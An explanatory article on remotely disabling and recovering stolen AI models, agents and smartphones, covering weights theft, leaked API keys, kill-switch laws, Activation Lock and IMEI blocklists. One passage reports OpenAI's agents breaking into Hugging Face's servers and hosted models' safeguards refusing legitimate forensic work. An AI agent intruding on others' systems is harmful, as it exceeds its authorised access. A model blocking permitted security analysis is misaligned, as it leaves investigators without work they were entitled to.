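# Remote disabling and recovery for lost or stolen AI models and agents

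## What it means to lose an AI model or agent

Remote disabling means making a device, an account or a piece of software stop working from a distance, usually because it has been lost or stolen. The owner of a missing smartphone, for example, can lock it over the network, report it to the carrier and the police, and sometimes get it back. Thieves now take artificial intelligence (AI) systems too. In the second quarter of 2026, Google's threat researchers saw extortion gangs steal companies' proprietary AI models, along with prompts and source code, and threaten to publish them unless the companies paid, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (2026). The victims were in technology, healthcare, pharmaceuticals and media, in North America and Europe. Which of the phone owner's remedies such a company can use depends on what it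 lost.

### Weights, hosted models and open-weight models

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input into an output, such as a question into an answer or a photograph into a label. Most current models learn from examples and store what they learn in their *weights*, a file of numbers that training repeatedly adjusts. CBS News, in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, puts the number of weights in the billions. A model with 20 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 40 gigabytes. It fits on a cheap memory stick and takes under six minutes to copy over a one-gigabit office connection.

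*Inference* means running a trained model on a new input. When someone types a question into a chatbot, a server performs inference and sends back the reply. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model without help from the people who trained it.

Most users never hold a model's weights. They use a *hosted model*, which runs on servers its owner controls, and reach it over a network. Customers of Anthropic's Claude, for example, send text to the company's servers and get text back. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone may download, such as Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot. The label "open source" usually also requires published code and training data and a licence to modify and share the whole. In an interview with CBS News, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compared a model to a helper, with some companies controlling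 how you deal with it and others letting you take it home and do what you like with it.

This difference determines who can step in when something goes wrong. When Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, it banned their accounts, which was possible because every request passed through its systems. Moonshot can't do the same when someone runs Kimi K3 on a private machine, because there is no account to close.

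That independence can also be useful. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a popular hub for sharing models. Hugging Face's investigators tried to analyse the attack with hosted models, but the safeguards on those models blocked the work as if it were an attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the investigators then ran an open-weight model, GLM 5.2, on their own machines, so none of the credentials involved in the attack left the company. Nobody outside the company could refuse their requests or cut off their access, and a stolen model is hard to stop for the same reason.

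### Agents and credentials

An *agent* is a model connected to tools, memory and credentials so that it can act for someone. A travel agent, for example, might read an employee's calendar, choose a flight and pay for it with the company card. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) adds that an agent works with little or no human oversight and may hand tasks to other agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) identifies the ability to act directly on connected systems as the important difference between agents and earlier generative models. A stranger who takes control of an agent can therefore use it to spend money, not only to produce text.

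It does so with a *credential*, which is a key, password or token that a service accepts as proof of permission. The most common one in AI work is the API key. An API, or application programming interface, lets one program use another, and the key is a long string of characters that a customer's software attaches to each request so that the provider knows whom to bill. The service usually checks little besides this string, so a thief's request looks much like the customer's. *Revocation* means withdrawing a permission before it expires.

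An agent's authority comes almost entirely from its credentials rather than the model behind it. Someone who copies its login can do whatever the agent had permission to do, either by hand or with any program that presents the login.

### A bad Tuesday at Marrable

Marrable is an invented company whose sixty employees inspect bridges. It trained an open-weight model further on twelve years of its own photographs, and the resulting model finds cracks better than any other product on the market. The weights are a 40-gigabyte file on a server in the company's office. Marrable also pays an AI provider for a hosted model that drafts inspection reports. An agent built on the hosted model reads clients' e-mail, books inspection crews and orders parts, using its own login to the mail, calendar and purchasing systems.

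On one Tuesday, Marrable loses four things. An engineer leaves a laptop on a train, and another passenger takes it. A developer pastes the company's API key into a public code repository, where a stranger finds it before lunch. A colleague installs a free software package containing a hidden password stealer, which sends the agent's login abroad. An intruder downloads the crack-finding weights using an account that nobody closed after a contractor left in the spring.

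By evening the staff have noticed only that the laptop is missing. The reports still come out, the agent still books crews, and the model finds cracks as well as it did on Monday.

Attackers commonly get in through poisoned software packages. Infosecurity Magazine describes a criminal group, which Google tracks as UNC6780, that plants a credential stealer in open-source software, collects logins to AI tools and sells them to other gangs. Google's researchers also found a server that criminals were using to sort and test more than 23,800 harvested secrets, including API keys for AI services.

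### Three kinds of loss

The laptop is an *object that is gone*. A lost phone, robot or server belongs in the same class because each can be in only one place. If the passenger has the laptop, Marrable does not. Getting it back has its everyday meaning, which is that the laptop is visibly back in the office. If that fails, Marrable can try to make it useless to whoever has it and buy another, and the loss is then the price of a laptop.

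Losing a laptop is more serious if it held anything worth copying. If a password was saved on the disk, getting the machine back does not undo the loss, because the thief may have read the disk. This is one reason why *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide from the American research organisation RAND, advises companies to store weights on secure servers and keep them off local devices. Marrable followed that advice, so the passenger on the train got no model. A stolen server would have been worse, because someone might have copied the weights on it before it was returned.

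The API key and the agent's login are cases of *stolen access*. Marrable still has the credentials, but the thief knows them too, and would still know them after giving them back. To recover its access, Marrable must again become the only party that the service admits. It revokes the old credential, issues a new one to its own software, and then deals with whatever the thief did in between.

The interval can be expensive. Criminals who find a key to a hosted model often run up the victim's bill or resell the access, which investigators call LLMjacking, after the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) quotes Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, on cases it handled that year. Fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day, and at some organisations they reached $1 million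 before anyone revoked the access. These are the worst figures from Mandiant's cases, and a small firm with a spending cap would lose far less, but they show why early discovery matters more than the value of the key. A thief with Marrable's agent login could do a different kind of harm by ordering parts or writing to clients in the company's name, and revoking the login would not cancel an order that a supplier had already shipped.

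Intruders can gain access to a model without stealing a password. In April 2026 Anthropic was investigating how outsiders had reached Mythos, a model it had restricted to about 40 large technology firms. The outsiders, a small group from a private online forum, got in through a system reserved for Anthropic's vendors, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* (2026), citing Bloomberg. If intruders only use a model on its owner's servers, the owner can end the loss by closing the route they took.

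The crack-finding weights are an example of the remaining kind of loss, in which *someone makes a copy* while the owner keeps the original. Marrable's file is intact, so nothing draws attention to the theft, and the company may first hear of it from the thief. SecurityBrief describes a healthcare case of this kind that Mandiant investigated, in which attackers stole drug research and a proprietary AI model, then threatened to release both unless they received a ransom.

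Marrable still has its file, so "getting it back" would mean becoming its only holder again. That would require the thief, and everyone to whom the thief passed the file, to erase every copy, and Marrable would need a way to check that they had. Paying a ransom would get it only a promise to delete the file. A court can order a known holder to delete the file but can do little about unknown ones. Casper and colleagues describe the risks from models as spreading "internationally and irreversibly once weights are released". This applies to a thief's release as well as a deliberate one, because digital copies are free to make and leave no trail back to their source.

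A copied model can also reveal some of the techniques used to make it. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out that weights are a discrete object that a company can keep in one guarded place, while know-how is spread over code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. A competitor who studied Marrable's file might learn how the company trained the model, and locking the file would not undo that.

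The three kinds overlap in practice. In October 2026 criminals broke into Fireworks, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, and took billing details and customers' secrets. That was stolen access, and Fireworks began revoking the compromised credentials. Later that month intruders got in again through an outside cloud provider and reached customers' datasets. One customer, the software company Notion, learned of the problem on November 2, disconnected its systems and deleted all its data at Fireworks. Four days later Fireworks warned Notion that the intruders might already have had access to that data. Deleting it from Fireworks' servers would not have removed any copies the intruders had made.

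### Where a stop can act

Remote disabling works only at the four places where the thief has to go through something that the owner, or someone willing to help the owner, still controls.

One is the device or chip. If Marrable set it up beforehand, the stolen laptop can receive a command to lock or erase itself when it connects to the internet. Phones can also prevent a new user from setting them up after a reset. An AI chip could in principle stop running a model unless somebody kept renewing its permission.

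The service that runs a model is another point of control. The provider of the hosted model can refuse a customer's requests or withdraw the model from everyone. Marrable can only ask the provider to do so, or use whatever controls the provider offers on its account page. Marrable runs the service for the crack-finding model itself and could switch the server off in a minute, but its own inspectors would then have no model, and the intruder's copy would still work.

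Revoking the leaked API key stops the stranger who found it without affecting the provider's other customers. Revoking the agent's login takes more care because the mail, calendar and purchasing systems each accept or reject credentials independently. If Marrable closes the mail account but forgets purchasing, the thief can keep ordering parts.

That leaves the model file, which gives an owner the fewest options after a theft. A weights file contains only numbers, with no mechanism for contacting the owner before someone uses it, so any protection has to be in place before the copy leaves. RAND's guide recommends encrypting weights both in storage and in transit, so that a thief who takes the file without the decryption key cannot use it. However, a server ordinarily has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and an intruder with enough control of that server can take them at that point.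 Marrable's intruder did not need to wait for decryption, because the company had left the file unencrypted so that its engineers could load it faster.

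## How phone kill-switch laws work

Unlike a weights file, an iPhone has to contact Apple every time someone sets it up. Setup stops if Apple's records link the phone to another person's account. In 2014 Minnesota and California passed laws meant to make an anti-theft lock available to everyone who buys a smartphone, and the press called them kill-switch laws. California's is stricter.

### What California requires

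State Senator Mark Leno wrote the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 962* (2014), and San Francisco's district attorney, George Gascón, sponsored it. According to its findings, smartphone thefts made up 30 to 40% of robberies in many big American cities. In San Francisco, more than half of all robberies in 2012 involved a mobile device. Leno argued that the police could not keep up, and that the best deterrent was to make stolen phones worthless to buyers.

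The law covers smartphones manufactured on or after July 1, 2015 and sold in California after that date. It defines a smartphone as a phone that runs a mobile operating system, works on 4G networks or their successors, and handles calls, texts, e-mail, apps and the web. The definition excludes basic phones, tablets and laptops, so the law would not have covered the laptop that Marrable's engineer left on the train.

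Every covered phone must come with what the law calls a "technological solution". Once someone triggers it and the signal reaches the phone, it must be able to block everyone except the authorized user from calling, texting, browsing and using apps. Calls to 911, public emergency alerts and calls to one emergency number the owner chose in advance must still work. The lock must be reversible so that an owner who gets the phone back can use it again.

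During the first setup, the phone only has to prompt its user to switch the lock on, and the user can decline or turn it off later. Only the user, or a person the user has specifically selected, may turn it off, which presumably keeps a shop from disabling the lock on all the phones it sells. People often describe the lock as on by default, and an analysis for legislators, the Assembly Committee on Business, Professions and Consumer Protection's *SB 962* (2014), described a tool that would operate by default unless the user opted out, but the law doesn't require this.

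SB 962's harder technical requirement is that the lock survive a *hard reset*, which returns a phone to its factory state. The law requires this because a thief who wants to sell a phone as new would naturally reset it first. The lock must also survive a downgrade to an older version of the operating system and prevent anyone but the authorized user from reactivating the phone on a wireless network.

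Sales of second-hand phones are exempt, as are phones that a pawnbroker holds as security for a loan. A model that first appeared before 2015 is also exempt if its maker cannot reasonably re-engineer it. Anyone who knowingly sells a non-compliant phone at retail risks a civil penalty of $500 to $2,500 per phone, and only public prosecutors can sue for it. A seller is not liable if hackers defeat a lock, unless the maker had already warned that nobody could fix the flaw.

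SB 962 does not give police their own means of disabling phones. Any government request to use the lock to cut off service had to follow section 7908 of the state's Public Utilities Code, which Public.Law reproduces. Under that section, an agency needed a narrow order from a judge, based on probable cause of unlawful use and on a serious and immediate danger to the public. In an emergency that threatened death or great injury, the agency could act first, but it had to apply to a court within six hours, or within 24 hours if six was impossible.

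The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1034* (2017) repealed Section 7908 and put a similar rule in the Penal Code. The new rule also requires that an interruption leave people ample other ways to communicate, and it lets the customer ask a court to restore the service. The phone law still refers to Section 7908, as the copy in Legalfina's *Section § 22760* shows. The outdated reference probably makes little practical difference, because the Penal Code rule restricts government interruptions of service in its own right.

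### Minnesota's law and the industry's promise

Minnesota acted three months earlier, when the governor signed the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 241* on May 14, 2014. A new smartphone must come with free anti-theft functions already loaded "or be capable of downloading that functionality", so a phone that can install a suitable free app complies. The law does not require a prompt at setup or a lock that survives a reset, and its phone article sets no fine. MPR News' *Will the "kill switch" cellphone law help Minnesotans?* (2014) reported that Sean Hollister, a writer at The Verge, considered the law toothless. The phone rule's wording was the same in the state's 2025 statutes.

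The same act is much tougher on dealers in used phones. A dealer must record each seller's name and identity document, keep the record for three years, photograph the seller's face, and pay by mailed cheque or electronic transfer. Dealers may not buy from anyone under 18, and deliberately breaching these rules is a misdemeanour. Like the lock, the rules target theft by making stolen phones harder to sell.

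Minnesota's "preloaded or downloadable" wording closely follows wording the industry had published a month before. On April 15, 2014, with the Minnesota vote approaching, CTIA (2014), the American wireless industry association, announced a voluntary commitment by 14 companies, including Apple, Google, Samsung and the four largest American carriers. New models made after July 2015 would offer a free tool that could wipe the owner's data, make the phone inoperable to others, prevent reactivation, and undo all this if the owner recovered the phone. The industry's *Joint Report on Smartphone Antitheft Functionality* reproduces the full commitment for Minnesota's legislators, which promises to prevent reactivation only "to the extent technologically feasible".

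The industry had promised most of what SB 962 demanded. The remaining dispute was over how many owners would have the lock switched on. A thief cannot see whether a phone has a lock, so the lock deters theft only if most phones have one. The bill's supporters compared it to vaccination, where 80 to 95% of people may need the vaccine before a disease stops spreading. They argued that a tool each customer had to find and download would never reach that level of use.

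A coalition of companies and business groups replied that a mandate would take away customers' choice and hurt competition, and that state-by-state rules would cause trouble for manufacturers. Its letter also described a switch that would leave phones "permanently inoperable", which the bill did not allow. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 962* (2014) records the Assembly's vote as 53 to 20. It also lists the League of California Cities among the opponents, although the League had written in support that April. The Assembly had since added a clause barring cities from making their own phone rules, which may explain the change.

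Defaults came up again the next year, when advisers to the Federal Communications Commission urged companies to ship phones with locking and remote wiping already turned on, according to Broadcasting & Cable's *Wireless Companies Update Anti-Theft Tools*. CTIA responded by revising its promise, saying it would make the tools "widely adopted" and easy to keep on.

### One theft, step by step

Suppose one of Marrable's inspectors, on a job in London, has an iPhone snatched outside a railway station.

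The protection began months earlier, when the inspector signed in to a personal Apple account with location services on. This turned on Find My, Apple's service for locating lost devices, which in turn switched on Activation Lock. According to Apple's *Use Find My and Activation Lock for lost devices*, the company then stores the account on its activation servers and links it to the device. From that point, turning off Find My, erasing the phone or reactivating it requires the account password or the phone's passcode.

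After the theft, the inspector borrows a colleague's phone, signs in to Apple's website and sends a command. The command can show the stolen phone on a map, make it ring, mark it as lost or erase it. An Android owner can do much the same through Google and lock the screen from any web browser.

The command may not reach a stolen phone, because thieves wrap phones in foil to block the signal. In September 2026 London officers waded into a pond after a fleeing suspect and pulled out six phones wrapped this way, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met seizes hundreds of stolen phones as thefts hit four-year low* (2026). While the foil is on, or the battery is flat, the inspector can neither lock the phone nor see where it is. SB 962 doesn't require the lock to work until the command has been "successfully communicated to the smartphone". Android's Offline Device Lock, described in Google's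 *Android 15 FAQs*, is a partial remedy that locks the screen automatically after the phone has been without a network for a set period.

The thief sells the phone to a middleman, who erases it to resell as a clean device. If the phone had only a screen lock, erasing it would remove the lock along with the inspector's photographs, and the middleman could then resell it.

The *activation check* comes next, when a buyer, perhaps on another continent, switches the phone on and connects it to Wi-Fi. The phone requests an activation certificate, a digital document, from an Apple server. Apple's *Activation Lock security* states that setup won't progress without a valid certificate. Because the server's record still links the phone to the inspector's account, the screen asks for the inspector's login, and without it the buyer cannot finish setup.

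### Why the server does most of the work

The buyer would have seen the same screen even if the inspector had never sent the command, because enrolment had created the record before the theft. The phone's resale value depends on that record, which the thief cannot physically reach because it is stored in Apple's data centre. The command is still worth sending, since it can protect the data, show the phone's location and display a phone number for an honest finder.

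A reader of security technologist Bruce Schneier's *Cell Phone Kill Switches Mandatory in California* suggested that Android users could defeat the switch by filtering out the kill command on the phone. This might stop the command, but it would not help a thief use a reset phone, which needs the owner's login.

For devices that belong to an organisation, Apple offers a version in which the company's management software locks or unlocks a phone by contacting Apple's servers directly. This happens "entirely server-side", so the state of the phone doesn't matter. Marrable would do well to use this version, because under the ordinary one a departing employee could leave a company phone tied to a private account, and the company would need a bypass code to unlock it. If the management software does not collect that code from a newly supervised iPhone within 15 days, nobody can retrieve the code.

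However, a server can disable a phone by withholding a certificate only if the phone requires one. Google's Factory Reset Protection was long weak on this point. After a reset, an Android phone requires the previous screen lock or a Google account that was on the phone. For years the setup wizard, the series of screens that greets a new user, enforced this requirement. Android Enterprise's *Factory Reset Protection* acknowledges that the wizard was never meant as a security barrier and that people found ways round it.

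Android 15 moved enforcement deeper into the system. Based on code changes, Android Authority reported that the phone appears to keep one copy of a secret key with the user's data and another in storage that survives a reset. If an unauthorized reset destroys the first copy, someone has to sign in to supply a match. Until then, the phone blocks new accounts, new screen locks and new apps. According to Android Authority (2025), Google announced in May 2025 that a phone will force another reset if it detects an attempt to bypass setup.

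Because phone locks have become harder to bypass, thieves target the owner. The Metropolitan Police describe criminals who contact victims on their other devices, pose as trusted organisations and ask for the passwords that unlock the stolen phone. Some threaten the victim. A thief who obtains the inspector's login can release the phone just as the inspector could.

### Did thefts fall?

Apple introduced Activation Lock in September 2013, almost two years before either state's rule took effect, so the earliest figures measure the effect of the lock, not the laws. In London, iPhone thefts fell 24% within months while Samsung thefts rose 3%. IBTimes UK's *Apple Kill Switch Makes Stolen iPhones Unsellable Worldwide* takes these numbers from a report by Secure Our Smartphones, a campaign led by officials in New York, San Francisco and London. In February 2015, officials from the three cities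 announced that in the first twelve months, iPhone thefts had dropped 25% in New York and 40% in San Francisco, and thefts of all smartphones had halved in London.

All of these are before-and-after counts. Nobody ran a controlled comparison of otherwise similar owners with and without the lock. The Samsung figure comes closest. If heavier policing had caused the fall in iPhone thefts, Samsung thefts should have fallen too, but they didn't. Some thieves may have switched brands, though, in which case Londoners as a whole gained less than the 24% suggests.

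San Francisco was also increasing policing on its transit system at the same time. The transit agency reported a 77% drop in smartphone thefts after a $1 million federal grant paid for more police, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. That figure covers only public transport and may not cover the same period as the citywide one, but it is large enough that the lock can't be assumed to explain all of the city's 40% drop.

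The effect of the laws themselves is even harder to isolate. By July 2015, the big manufacturers had already promised a similar tool nationwide, and they were unlikely to build a separate phone for California. Researchers therefore had no group of American buyers unaffected by the law to use for comparison.

### London in 2025 and 2026

In 2024, a decade after the lock appeared, London's police recorded 81,439 phone thefts and robberies. In *Phone thieves are losing their grip on London*, the city's mayor, Sadiq Khan, writes that four out of five phones stolen in the city are iPhones and puts the whole trade at £50 million a year. Sir Mark Rowley, who heads the Metropolitan Police, said that about 80% of the devices had been coming back into use abroad.

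Rowley blamed "security flaws" for this. One possible flaw is that Apple's rules let someone turn off Find My with just the phone's passcode. A thief who watches the owner enter it before taking the phone may not need the account password.

Gangs had built a business exporting stolen phones that they could reactivate. In December 2024, staff at a warehouse near Heathrow found a box of about 1,000 iPhones bound for Hong Kong, and police footage shows an alarm sounding inside a package. The National's *How London police stole a march on the rampant phone theft* (2026) reports that the investigation led to a gang that sent up to 40,000 phones to China in 2024 and 2025. Officers said this was about 40% of the phones stolen in London during the period, though it is nearer a quarter of the police totals for those two full years. Street thieves received $400 a phone, and some phones resold for as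 much as $5,000. Three men were sentenced in September 2026 to prison terms of six and a half to nine and a half years.

In March 2026 Rowley told the manufacturers that his force would ask the government to legislate unless they made stolen phones unusable. The force wanted anti-theft protection on by default and better access to handset identity numbers, which help the police return phones to their owners. LBC's *Police push for phone companies to be forced to make stolen handsets* reported that in June Apple turned on Stolen Device Protection by default for all users, which blocks a thief from changing the owner's passwords. Apple also began telling the police whether phones on their list of thefts had come back into use.

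Rowley said that the share of stolen phones returning to use had fallen from 80% to 20% or less. This is the most direct evidence that a tighter lock works, because the lock is meant to prevent reuse. The figures probably overstate the drop a little, since a phone stolen in May had only weeks to reach a foreign buyer before Rowley spoke in June, and some of those phones may have returned to use later.

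The theft counts are less clear. London recorded 71,867 offences in 2025, 12% fewer than the year before, but that fall came before Apple changed its default. Offences in the first five months of 2026 were down 20.6% from the same months of 2025. For January to August the drop was 19%, so there is no sign that the decline sped up after June. The National reports a 29% fall over the year to August 2026, but its own counts, 71,979 and 55,797, give 22%. August 2026 had 3,963 offences, the fewest for any August since 2022, when there were 3,311.

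The police also put drones, fast electric bikes and live facial recognition into the worst areas during these months. In September 2026 they arrested more than 700 people and visited 220 second-hand phone shops. *Apple global security change 'protects phones from being stolen'* (Carey, 2026) links the halving of thefts in one hotspot to a two-year police campaign. The before-and-after counts don't show how much of the drop came from policing and how much from Apple's change.

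An activation lock also leaves a thief with parts to sell, such as the screen, battery and cameras. Khan describes middlemen who break phones up for parts, and London's police and Apple now track how many stolen phones are broken up. If the share broken up rises as reactivations fall, the price of a stolen phone will settle at the value of its parts, which is much less than $5,000.

Google has expanded its default theft protections country by country. *New Android Theft Protection Feature Updates* (Stanetsky, Ferracioli and colleagues, 2026) announced that new phones activated in Brazil would have two protections turned on by default. One locks the screen when the phone's sensors detect that it has been snatched, and the other allows remote locking from a browser. Google says it has also widened its default protections in Britain, and Samsung is working with the Home Office on similar measures.

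The British government has so far concentrated on police powers. Ministers are introducing a power for police to search a property without a warrant if a stolen device's signal leads there. In June the Metropolitan Police asked the Home Secretary for a law requiring manufacturers to make stolen phones unusable and to publish how many return to use. The force was still asking for this law in October, after it had welcomed Apple's change.

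### The objections of the EFF and Schneier

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group in San Francisco, opposed SB 962. In a letter to the Assembly, the EFF (2014) accepted that anti-theft technology could play an important part but objected to the state requiring it. It argued that owners already had dozens of tools to choose from, and that a mandate would favour whichever one the manufacturer picked, so a weaker tool might crowd out better ones.

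The law's wording addresses some of these objections. It requires a result, leaves the choice of hardware or software to the maker, and allows anyone to offer further tools. Android's lock has also changed a good deal since 2015, which suggests that the law did not freeze one design in place, as critics feared. The EFF may have been right that independent security firms would lose business to the built-in locks.

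The EFF's other objection was that people besides the owner would want to use a switch built into every phone. In 2011 BART, San Francisco's regional rail system, shut off mobile service during a protest. California responded with section 7908, which restricted such shutdowns. In the EFF's view, the section also gave them a legal procedure, and SB 962 would add the technical means. The EFF complained too that the bill was not explicit about who could trigger the switch. The complaint was fair, because the final text uses the phrase "authorized user" throughout without defining it.

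Supporters could point to the court-order rule and to the owner's right to turn the lock off. The EFF replied to the second point, fairly, that people rarely change default settings. Both sides therefore expected nearly everyone to keep the lock on, but supporters welcomed this because they were counting on it to reach something like herd immunity.

Schneier also worried about abuse by private individuals, such as a hacker who might disable strangers' phones for fun or revenge. He quotes Hanni Fakhoury, an EFF lawyer, who imagined a stalker disabling a victim's phone to prevent a call to the police. SB 962 addresses the most serious part of that risk by keeping 911 available on a locked phone, though the victim would still lose access to messages, maps and friends' numbers. Manufacturers have tried to make malicious locking harder. Qualcomm designed a lock whose commands the phone's hardware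 authenticates, and in January 2026 Google added an optional security question to its remote lock so that only the real owner could trigger it.

Schneier later added a note that users could opt out. Another warning has proved more accurate: manufacturers would not make a separate phone for California, so the lock would spread worldwide while California's limits on government use would apply only in California. Apple's 2026 default did apply worldwide. In London the owner's account still decides whether a phone will activate, and the police give Apple a list of stolen devices for tracking. If a future British law required Apple to refuse activation to every phone on that list, the police would help decide which phones work, and Parliament would have to write its own version of the court-order rule.

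## Reporting a lost phone and getting it back

Marrable's inspector had an iPhone snatched outside a London station and has locked it from a colleague's phone. The inspector still has to deal with a mobile operator, the police and an insurer, and decide whether to erase the phone. Some of these steps rule out others, so the order matters.

### What to do, in order

The first step is to mark the phone as lost. Apple's *If your iPhone or iPad was stolen* explains that the owner can sign in to do this without a verification code, which might otherwise go to the stolen phone. Lost Mode locks the phone with its passcode and keeps the thief from changing the owner's Apple account. Khan notes that Android owners can lock a phone using just its number and a verification step. If the inspector had never turned on Find My, it would be impossible to lock or erase the phone, and the best remaining step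 would be to change the account password. The inspector should also leave out the optional contact number, because a thief could use it to trick the inspector, even though it would help an honest finder.

The owner then calls the mobile operator, which suspends the line, sends a replacement SIM card and blocks the handset. *Device Blocking and Data Sharing Recommended Practice* (2022), from the GSMA, the global trade body for mobile operators, advises members to block a phone within an hour of the owner's call, without asking for a police report. A blocked phone has no mobile data, so it can receive a later erase command only over Wi-Fi. That is a good reason to lock the phone before calling the operator. The phone may still show up on the map, because nearby Apple devices can pick up its Bluetooth signal unless the thief has wrapped it in foil.

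Third, a British victim reports the theft to the police online or by calling 101, gives the handset's identity number, and receives a crime reference number for an insurance claim. Mata, in *What to do if you are the victim of a phone theft*, also suggests calling the bank, because a thief may be able to make some payments through Apple Pay or Google Wallet without another login.

Apple warns owners not to retrieve a stolen phone themselves, but the police may not retrieve it either. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) on phone theft, Steve Race, a member of the parliamentary committee, described tracking a stolen phone to south London and then, within two days, to Algeria. The police gave Race a crime number and little else. James Conway, who then led the Metropolitan Police's work on phone theft, told the same hearing that officers combine many owners'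 location data to find the buildings where gangs collect phones, so a report can help the police even if the owner never gets the phone back.

The insurance claim can follow once the inspector has a crime number. Apple's *How to find your lost iPhone or iPad* tells customers with its theft cover to keep the phone in Find My, and on their account, until Apple has fully approved the claim. Removing a stolen phone from Find My is a mistake at any stage, because it lifts the activation lock. After a payout the phone usually belongs to the insurer, so a customer who later gets it back may have to hand it over.

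Erasing the phone should normally come last, since nobody can undo it. On iOS 15 or later the owner can still locate an erased iPhone, but on older software erasing it ends tracking. Waiting is safer for owners who use Stolen Device Protection, because turning off Lost Mode then requires the owner's face or fingerprint, so a thief who knows the passcode can't get in. Without that protection, an inspector whose phone holds clients' e-mail has more reason to erase it early.

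In India, an owner needs a police report, an identity document and a replacement SIM card before filling in the government's blocking form, which requires a code sent to the new SIM. Under Indian rules, a replacement SIM can't receive text messages for its first 24 hours, and the Ministry of Communications allows up to another 24 hours for the block. A thief may therefore have two days of service, compared with perhaps an hour in Britain. However, these requirements let the ministry know who asked for the block.

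### How operators share a blocklist

Every device that connects to a mobile network has an International Mobile Equipment Identity (IMEI), a 15-digit serial number. The GSMA issues the first eight digits to the maker for a particular model. The next six distinguish up to a million handsets under that eight-digit code, and the last is a check digit calculated from the others. The number also appears on the phone's box, so the box is worth keeping.

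Each operator keeps a database of blocked IMEIs. Whenever a phone joins the network or moves to a new area, the network looks up its IMEI and, if it is listed, denies the phone all service except emergency calls. Changing the SIM doesn't get around the block, because the IMEI belongs to the handset. The block covers only mobile networks, though, so a thief who gets past the phone's own locks can still use it on Wi-Fi. According to IANS's *Sanchar Saathi helped recover over 14 lakh lost phones* (2026), Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, told radio listeners in November 2026 that after a block "no one will be able to use the phone", which is too strong.

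Operators exchange their lists through the GSMA's Device Registry, and its guidance asks them to upload new entries and download everyone else's every hour. The rules are in the GSMA's *SG.18 Device Registry Specification and Access Policy* (2026). Every entry has a reason code, and each code has a matching code that cancels it. An operator that lists a phone under code 11, "stolen or lost", removes it under code 14, "found". Only the organisation that made an entry can remove it. Manufacturers, insurers and resellers may also add numbers, but only operators that agree to block the listed phones may download the list.

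According to CTIA, more than 170 contributors in over 45 countries supply the blocklist. Darren Scates, the Metropolitan Police's chief digital officer, told MPs that only about 10% of operators take part, and that coverage is poor in the Middle East and in most of Africa and the Far East. His force had given Apple and Google the IMEIs of about 4,000 stolen phones and asked where they had reconnected. About three quarters had gone abroad, with about 28% each in Algeria and China (including Hong Kong). Scates thought criminals were moving their trade to places the blocklist doesn't cover.

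Sharing can also fail within one country. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Insecurity of Lost/Stolen Phone Reporting Services*, tested the system on three major American carriers. A phone they reported lost to one carrier still worked on the other two a week later, according to Help Net Security's *Getting a stranger's phone kicked off the cellular network* (2026). Operators are free to let such phones keep working, because the hourly exchange is only a recommendation and each operator chooses which entries to download.

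### Altered and copied numbers

An IMEI is meant to be permanent, but people with the right equipment can rewrite it. India prohibits anyone except the manufacturer from changing one, or from possessing hardware or software that they know is set up to change it. The country's communications ministry warns that unauthorised repair shops may tamper with the number.

Replacing a stolen phone's IMEI with an invented number is risky for the thief, since Indian networks reject invalid ones. Copying the IMEI of somebody else's phone is safer. Blocking a copied number would also cut off the honest owner, so the GSMA advises operators not to block an IMEI that they know someone has duplicated, which also protects the thief. Phones with two SIM slots create another gap because they have two IMEIs, and an owner who reports only one may leave the other working.

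Russia is building a register that will restrict any phone not listed in it, whereas a blocklist stops only the phones it lists. Профиль's *Правительство утвердило правила работы государственной базы IMEI мобильных устройств* sets out the government's rules, which apply to phones that first join a Russian network from April 2027. A phone whose IMEI (its identification number) is missing from the state database will reach only emergency services and the sites its user needs to register it. People who bring a phone from abroad will have to enter its IMEI themselves. The system would make it harder for a thief to use an unlisted IMEI, but travellers who forget to register their phones would also lose normal service.

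### How many phones come back

India publishes unusually full figures on lost and stolen phones. By October 2026, people had used the government's Sanchar Saathi service to block 6.096 million of them. Operators and police had traced 3.785 million of the blocked phones and recovered more than 1.4 million, about 23% of those blocked, according to Prokerala's *Sanchar Saathi crosses 30 crore visits* (2026).

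Tracing works because the network records any attempt to use a blocked phone. When someone inserts a SIM card, the owner and the police station receive an alert, and the police also get the new SIM's number. ETV Bharat's *Sanchar Saathi Helps Recover Over 77,000 Stolen Handsets In July* (2026) reports 77,692 recoveries that month, about three times the figure for April 2025. Police in Hyderabad recovered 7,736 phones in 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Hyderabad Police Recover 7,736 Lost Phones worth Rs. 19.34 Cr in 2026* (2026). The stated value of Rs. 19.34 crore is exactly 25,000 rupees a phone, so it is probably a flat estimate. About 2.4 million of the phones traced nationally had not been recovered, so getting a phone back is evidently harder than locating it.

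London has done far worse. Thieves took 587,498 phones in the Metropolitan Police area between 2017 and February 2024, and 13,998 (2.4%) were recovered, according to a freedom-of-information release quoted in LBC's *Force tech giants to make stolen phones 'unusable bricks'*.

The two rates are not directly comparable. India's figure includes lost phones, which are probably easier to get back than stolen ones, and counts only phones whose owners or local police requested a block. London's covers all recorded thefts. Still, much of the gap is probably due to export, because networks keep checking a phone that stays in India against the national list, while most of London's stolen phones leave the country. London's police have since recovered phones in bulk by raiding middlemen before they can ship them. In April 2026 they seized more than 1,000 suspected stolen phones from one shop, according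 to the Metropolitan Police's *Met and Apple join forces to disrupt global criminal networks*.

### Proving that a phone is yours

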